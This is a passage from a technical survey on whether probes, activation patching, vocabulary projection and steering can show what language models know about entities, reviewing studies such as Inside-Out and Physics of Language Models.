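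The regression may have estimated figures that the model never learned, despite the paper's subtitle, "LLMs know more than they say". It can learn from its labelled examples that poorer counties have more overdue mortgages, then apply this to a new county whose income can be inferred from the hidden state. The researchers seem to accept this, since they say they are drawing on general economic understanding that may not include the exact figure. They also read the hidden state after the prompt had named the statistic, which worked better for regional data than using the place name alone. We therefore can't tell from the results how much information the hidden state at the place name contains.

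*Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) likewise reads birth years and populations from the hidden state at the question mark that ends a question, not from the state at the entity's name. At that point, the state may already contain the answer the model is about to write. The paper also keeps only entities for which the model answers correctly, which excludes any fact the model can't state.

A probe's accuracy also depends on how it is trained. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) argues that probes without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) favour features that don't change the model's answer as expected when researchers intervene on them. One of its tests uses Llama-2-7B's states at the last token of 8,000 names to predict the year of birth. It then measures the model's answer by asking for the next digit after "was born in 19" and computing the expected decade:

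$$\mathbb{E}[d] = \sum_{d=0}^{9} d\,P(d)$$

If the model gives "2" a probability of 0.7 and "3" a probability of 0.3, the expected decade is 2.3. This number can change by small amounts, so it can reveal a partial effect that a generated year would not show.

### A specification for a fair test

Suppose we want to know whether patching or a probe reads musicians' instruments better. A fair test would need the following:

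1. **The same states.** Each method receives the same vectors, from the same passages, layers and token positions. The test includes facts that the model doesn't state when prompted and reports them separately, so that the prompt used for patching doesn't also select the facts.
2. **A split by entity.** All passages about one musician go into the same part of the data. For dates and coordinates, a second split holds out whole periods or countries.
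3. **Equal answer sets.** Every method ranks the same list of instruments, and each instrument has at least ten musicians in the training data. For patching, this means comparing the probabilities of the complete names, not searching 20 tokens of text for a match.
4. **One setting, chosen on held-out data.** The researcher uses a development set to choose the source layer, the target layer, the wording of the inspection prompt and the strength of the probe's regularisation, then runs the test set once.
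5. **Baselines.** These include always giving the most common instrument, a probe trained on random labels, and a model that receives only the text. Static word vectors would show how much a probe can get from associations with the name.
6. **Uncertainty across entities.** With 100 test musicians and an accuracy of 50%, the 95% margin is about 10 percentage points either way. With 39, it is about 16.

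Ranking a fixed list can put patching at a disadvantage, because common instruments are likely continuations of almost any prompt. A probe learns from its labels how to correct for this. A similar correction for patching is to compare each probability with its value for the average musician's state $\bar h$:

$$\text{score}(a) = \log P(a \mid h) - \log P(a \mid \bar h)$$

If "guitar" has a probability of 0.30 for Davis and 0.40 for the average state, its score is −0.29. If "trumpet" has probabilities of 0.20 and 0.05, its score is 1.39, so it now ranks first. Researchers can also use the development set to decide whether to apply the correction.

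Li and colleagues' comparison on invented people met some of these conditions. However, patching still had 32 attempts, and the solver that fitted the probe ran for only five iterations, which may have been too few.

Giving every method the same set of possible answers also removes patching's main advantage, which is that it can name attributes nobody listed in advance. A second test should therefore use attributes that don't occur in the training labels. An ordinary probe can't output these attributes, but a probe that predicts rows of the unembedding matrix can, and so can the text-only baseline.

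### Choosing a readout

| Question | Suitable readout | Check to make first |
|---|---|---|
| Does the state encode one of a few common attributes in a simple form? | linear probe | accuracy on new entities and on random labels |
| Which attribute does the state lead to, when nearly every entity has a different one? | patching with one fixed pair of layers | patching in the name's input embeddings instead |
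| What does the model associate with the entity, without a relation in mind? | vocabulary projection | projections for similar entities |
| Roughly how much does the model know about the entity? | KEEN | the entity's category and popularity alone |
| What is the approximate date, place or amount? | regression | the average for the right country or century |
| What is the answer to a question that needs a full sentence? | activation oracle | the same question with another entity's states |

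Patching is quicker for a single musician, since training a probe first requires someone to label a few hundred others. A probe makes more sense for asking the same question about thousands of entities, and it leaves less doubt about whether the answer came from the hidden state.

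## Does a readable attribute count as a known fact?

Decoding "trumpet" from a model's hidden state for Miles Davis doesn't settle whether the model knows what he played. One could say that a model knows a fact if it states the fact reliably, if a probe can decode it, if the model's own layers can decode it, or if changing the hidden state changes the model's answer. All four criteria are reasonable, but each produces some false positives and some false negatives.

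### The model states it reliably

People who use a model see only its answers, so a fact that never appears in an answer is of no use to them. Judging a model by its answers also avoids the main problem with readouts, which is that a separate decoding model can add the fact itself. Asking the question in several wordings guards against a lucky answer.

But guesses can be consistent too. An ordinary Llama model's training data contains nothing about PersonaQA's Mohammad Aziz, yet the model might answer "Pakistan" to every version of the question because of his name.

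The criterion can also reject facts that a model has learned. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for cases in which a model ranks the right answer above wrong ones but rarely or never produces it. Their definition of knowledge starts with a function $S$ that scores each candidate answer to a question $q$. If $A$ is the set of correct answers, including paraphrases, and $B$ is a set of plausible wrong answers of the same type, the degree of knowledge is the share of pairs that the function puts in the right order:

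$$K_q = \frac{1}{|A|\,|B|}\sum_{a\in A}\sum_{b\in B}\mathbb{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,b)\big]$$

A score of 1 means every correct answer outranks every wrong one. The full definition averages the score over different wordings of the question, but the experiments used one wording per fact to save computation. An external scoring function uses only the model's output probabilities, while an internal one can use hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal function ranks the answers clearly better than every external function does.

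One question is which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The table shows how three functions score the candidate answers from Gemma 2 9B.

| Answer | Correct | Probability of generating it | Probability of calling it true | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
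| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Gemma usually answers "BMW", and in 1,000 samples it never produced "Volvo Buses", the answer given in the dataset. The probe reads the hidden state after Gemma has processed both the question and a candidate answer, and it ranks both correct answers above all four wrong ones. But it gives even the top-ranked answer less than a 50% chance of being correct, so it would reject all six if it were used to classify them one at a time. Both correct answers also repeat a word from the question, which makes the example less convincing.

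### How much do models know but not say?

Gekhman and colleagues tested chat versions of Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, which are hard to guess. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers, used a language model to mark them, and added the correct answer if it was missing.

The probe beat all three external scoring functions for every model on every relation. On average, it scored 40% higher than the best external function, with a gap of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. Llama's gap was small because asking it whether an answer was true worked much better than looking at the probability of generating that answer. Asking a model to judge a suggested answer will therefore reveal some facts that it doesn't produce unprompted.

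The size of the gap depends on which functions the researchers compared. Their definition requires the internal function to beat every possible external one, but they tested only three. They trained the probe on labelled answers to other questions and did not train any of the external functions. A trained external function might close part of the gap, and a better internal one might widen it. The 40% is therefore a poor estimate of how much more knowledge the models hold internally than appears in their outputs.

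In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 samples. Some of these cases could be luck. A random score would rank a single correct answer first 20% of the time against four wrong candidates, as in the Volvo example, and about 1% of the time against 100. To measure the role of luck, one could add a wrong answer that the model also never produces, such as another bus maker, and count how often the probe ranks it first.

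The probe also improved the models' answers a little. Accuracy was 21.2% when the models always chose the most likely next token and 23.7% when the probe picked from the 1,000 samples. It rose to 32.0% when the researchers added the missing correct answers to the candidates. On many of these questions, the models evidently had more trouble generating the right answer than the probe had recognising it.

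### A probe can decode it

These results are evidence of hidden knowledge only if what a probe decodes counts as knowledge. The best argument that it does is that a linear probe tested on new facts can't supply those facts itself. As a further safeguard, Gekhman and colleagues have the probe rank answers to the same question. A probe that judges isolated statements might succeed by detecting when a model is uncertain. A model can also be certain that one answer is wrong without knowing the right one.

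A probe can decode things that a model never learned. If decoding were enough, Llama would count as knowing the mortgage figures that Buckmann and colleagues' regression may only have estimated. Requiring that a fact be decodable would also exclude facts that a model does know, since Hernandez and colleagues' linear maps missed nearly all the chief executives that GPT-J could name.

The probe's position also matters. *Inside-Out* probes the model after it has processed the candidate answer, so the probed state only has to encode that "Volvo Buses" fits the question. The state at "Volvo B58" might not contain the manufacturer.

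### Biographies that a model can recite but not use

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, used probes to find where a model stores what it has learned about a person. They trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, which let them control all the training text about each person. In a typical six-sentence biography, Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996, spent her early years in Princeton, studied communications at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and worked for Meta Platforms in Menlo Park.

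After this training, they fine-tuned the models on questions about half the people and tested them on the other half. The results depended on how varied the biographies were.

| Biographies in the training text | Where probes found the attributes | Answers about the other half |
|---|---|---|
| One per person, sentences in a fixed order | spread over the words of the biography | near 0% correct |
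| Several per person, in varied wording or order | almost entirely at the name | much more accurate |

With one biography per person, the models memorised the text but could not answer questions about it. Larger models, longer training and different fine-tuning settings didn't solve the problem. Rewriting the biographies, shuffling their sentences or replacing "she" with the full name did help. This is probably because, with a fixed order, a model can learn to predict the university from everything that comes before it, including the birth date and Princeton. When the order and wording vary, the name is the most dependable clue, so the model is more likely to link the university to the name.

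A model trained on a single version of Forger's biography would probably give the right university if prompted with the first half of that text. That prompt alone would make the model appear to know the fact. Asking in several wordings would show that it doesn't, at least in a useful sense, and a probe at the name wouldn't find the university either. But the fact is still in the weights, so its absence from the name's hidden state doesn't mean the model never stored it.

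How well a model can retrieve facts about one person can also depend on how the training text presents other people. Rewriting the biographies of only some people, whom Allen-Zhu and Li call celebrities, made answers about the rest more accurate too. Adding questions about half the people to the original training text had a similar effect. Models trained this way answered 86.6% of questions about the other half correctly, even with a single biography per person.

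These models had between 124 million and 682 million parameters, and their training text was almost entirely biographies. Real models are trained on many different texts about Miles Davis, so the problem is more likely to arise with obscure people. It probably doesn't explain the failures on PersonaQA, because Li and colleagues had language models generate 500 texts about each person. But their models learned these facts through fine-tuning, which may work differently from training on the facts from the start.

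### The model's own layers can decode it

Requiring an attribute to be linearly readable is somewhat arbitrary, since a model's later layers can compute non-linear functions. Patching uses the layers that process the state in practice. If those layers can recover "trumpet" from the state, it contains enough information for the model to use, in whatever form.

But those layers can also supply facts of their own. A decoding model trained on texts about the world of Li and colleagues' invented people sometimes got those people's attributes right from the states of a Llama that had never read about them. By this criterion, the Llama would count as knowing those attributes. The criterion can also miss an entity that is probably still in the state, as when Vicuna described the placeholder instead of Paris Hilton.

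If we only want to know whether the model as a whole has the fact, it doesn't matter which layers supply it. But in that case, patching has little advantage over asking the model directly.

### Changing the state changes the answer

Intervening on a hidden state can show that the model uses the information in it, which decoding alone can't show. However, some interventions change how readily the model answers, which is different from changing a fact.

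In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found directions in hidden states that mark whether a model recognises an entity. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and asked Gemma 2 about their attributes. They counted an entity as known if Gemma got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the rest.

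To find the directions, they used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state down into a few active directions from a large learned set. They scored each direction at the last token of the name by how often it was active on known and unknown entities:

$$s = f_{\text{known}} - f_{\text{unknown}}$$

A direction active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85, the difference between the two rates. The researchers chose the direction whose lowest score across the four types of entity was highest, so it had to distinguish known from unknown songs as well as players. They chose a direction for unknown entities in the same way, with the difference reversed. In Gemma 2 2B, the known direction was active on "Michael Jordan" and the unknown one on the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The best directions were in the middle layers.

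They then asked the chat version of the model about a made-up player called Wilson Brown. It normally declined to answer, but when they added the known direction to its hidden states, it invented details about him, so the representation controlled the answer even though there was no fact to represent. Adding the unknown direction made the model decline to answer a question about a well-known player. We can't tell from this refusal whether the model has the fact, because the weights are the same as before.

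Adding the unknown direction made Gemma 2 2B decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, while adding the known direction reduced refusals only slightly. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The added vectors were about twice as long as the hidden state, so they may exaggerate how much influence these directions normally have. But preventing the model's layers from writing the unknown direction greatly reduced refusals, which suggests that the model does use it.

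Ferrando and colleagues found that the unknown direction weakens the attention heads that normally carry attributes from the name to the end of the prompt. Recognition is therefore part of recall, but the direction doesn't contain an attribute. It could be equally active for a trumpeter and a novelist if the model recognises neither. KEEN's estimates of how much a model knows about an entity may partly reflect this kind of recognition.

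### Swapping France for China

*Which* entity the model is answering about is a different matter from whether it recognises one. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues changed the entity with the Jacobian lens, which assigns a direction to each word that a hidden state can make a model more likely to say. To swap a source word for a target word, they put the two directions $v_s$ and $v_t$ into a matrix $V$, computed their coefficients in the state with the pseudoinverse $V^{\dagger}$, and exchanged the coefficients:

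$$c = V^{\dagger}h, \qquad h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ swaps the two entries of $c$. Suppose a state is $(3, 0.5, 2)$, where the first component is along the direction for "France" and the second is along the direction for "China". The swapped state is $(0.5, 3, 2)$, and everything outside the two directions stays the same.

When the researchers applied the same swap to several prompts about France, including ones about its capital, language and continent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the answers for China. Across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the correct answer for the new concept came first in 76 of 192 trials. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101.

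Swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials for countries and 0 of 48 for numbers, with 76 successes across all categories. After a failed swap, Claude usually still gave the correct answer for the original concept. If we counted a fact as known only when an intervention like this worked, we would have to conclude that Claude doesn't know simple facts about numbers, even though it answers questions about them correctly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that Claude may calculate with small numbers in some other way, or that its working representation of a number doesn't match the direction for the number's name. The states generally had only weak components along the number words' directions, which is consistent with both explanations.

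The country results also help show whether a hidden state holds a country's attributes or only identifies the country. The swap exchanges two directions and leaves the rest of the state for France in place, including whatever earlier layers had added about Paris or the French language, yet Claude answers as if the prompt were about China. So the country's identity seems to matter more than any attributes already stored with it, and later layers can look up the capital from the identity. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the researchers made the swap at every position and over a band of layers, so the model could have replaced what it had stored about France at many points.

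The direction for one concept may partly contain the answer, so that swapping "spider" for "ant" also brings in some of "6", an ant's number of legs. On two-step questions, however, swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% of the network's depth earlier than swapping the answers. This suggests that Claude uses the concept before it has computed the answer.

The researchers used their template lens for names longer than one token. When they asked the model for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* and *The Nutcracker*, swapping Tchaikovsky's template for Beethoven's changed the answer from "Russian" to "German", but swapping the directions for the names' first tokens did not.

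### The part of a concept that reaches the output

The directions that the lens assigns to words make up only a small part of how Claude represents a concept. To measure this part, Gurnee and colleagues took the hidden state just before Claude's reply to a request such as "Tell me about France" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split the result into a combination of up to 16 lens directions (the verbalizable part) and a remainder.

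They used each part to try to change Claude's choice, for example from "soccer" to "rugby", when it had to think of an item in a category and name it. They used interventions of equal size in every condition.

| Vectors used in the swap | Share of the concept vector's variance | New concept among the top five outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Lens directions for the two words | not applicable | 88% |
| Verbalizable parts | 6–7% | 59% |
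| Remainders | about 93% | 5% |

This result partly follows from the method, because the lens selects directions by their average effect on the words a model produces. Choosing a sport is also different from recalling a fact.

A test with two-step questions is more relevant because the model never has to say the intermediate concept. In this test, the verbalizable part accounted for 10–15% of the variance, and swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, but this fell to 6% when the researchers kept the new concept from re-entering the lens directions in later layers. The remainder therefore has some effect on the answer, but mostly because later layers turn it into a verbalizable form.

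A vocabulary readout may thus be better at finding what a model can report than at finding everything it represents. A large part of the state could carry information that rarely shows up as a list of words. We can't conclude that the readout misses 93% of the model's knowledge, though, because variance measures the size of a component, not how many facts it contains.

### What a list of words leaves out

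In two experiments, Gurnee and colleagues found information that the model used but that did not appear in the lens. In one, Claude had to continue a passage with lines of a consistent width. It broke the lines in about the right place, so it must have tracked their length, but no number words appeared in the lens. When the task was to report the number of characters in a line, numbers appeared at 20 positions. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed the reported length from 46 to 65, but the same kind of swap had no effect on where Claude broke the lines.

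The other experiment used passages in languages such as Spanish. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" and asked Claude for a famous author in the passage's language, the answer changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When they made the same swap and asked Claude to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens in both tasks, but only the answer about the author depended on it.

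If attributes of entities behave like line lengths, that could explain some of the failures on PersonaQA, where the text named a person but contained nothing that called for a country. This is a conjecture, because line length and language are properties of the passage, while a person's country has to come from the model's weights.

Gurnee and colleagues tested Claude on factual questions after removing the ten most active lens directions at each position over a band of layers, sparing directions for words that Claude was already likely to output. Scores hardly changed on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer, they fell well below those of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers describe one-step factual recall as automatic, meaning that it doesn't depend on the verbalizable directions, but the drop on TriviaQA is hard to reconcile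 with that.

One explanation is that recognising an answer depends less on verbalizable directions than producing one does. That would fit the results of *Inside-Out*, where models could often recognise answers they didn't generate. Another explanation is that TriviaQA questions often describe their subject indirectly, so the model has to identify the subject before it can recall anything about it. Comparing the same facts in multiple-choice and open form would help distinguish these explanations.

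### What does a failed readout show?

A failed readout is stronger evidence that the model doesn't know a fact if the readout usually succeeds on facts the model does know. Suppose a readout finds 60% of the facts a model knows and gets 5% of the others right by luck. It misses 40% of known facts and 95% of unknown ones, so a miss is about 2.4 times as likely if the model doesn't know the fact. If we started with even odds, after a miss we should be about 70% confident that the model doesn't know it.

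For some relations, a failed readout is almost no evidence that the model doesn't know the fact. If a linear readout finds only 6% of the chief executives that GPT-J can name and never succeeds by luck, it is 1.06 times as likely to fail for a name that GPT-J doesn't know as for one it does. A report of a failed readout should therefore include how often the same readout works on facts of the same relation that the model can state. The entities compared should be about equally well known, since facts about famous people may be easier to read.

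Further tests can narrow down the reason for a miss.

| Possible reason | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| The model never learned the fact | In several wordings, it ranks the right answer no higher than wrong answers of the same type |
| The model learned it only as part of one passage | It can complete the original passage but can't answer questions about it |
| The state identifies the entity, and later layers supply the fact | The model answers correctly, and swapping only the entity's identity changes the answer to match the new entity |
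| The state holds the fact in a form that the vocabulary misses | A probe can read the attribute for new entities, but projection can't |

The first result comes closest to showing that the model lacks the fact, but the evidence would be stronger if a probe trained to recognise correct answers also failed. Even then, the model might have memorised the fact as part of a passage that nobody tried as a prompt.
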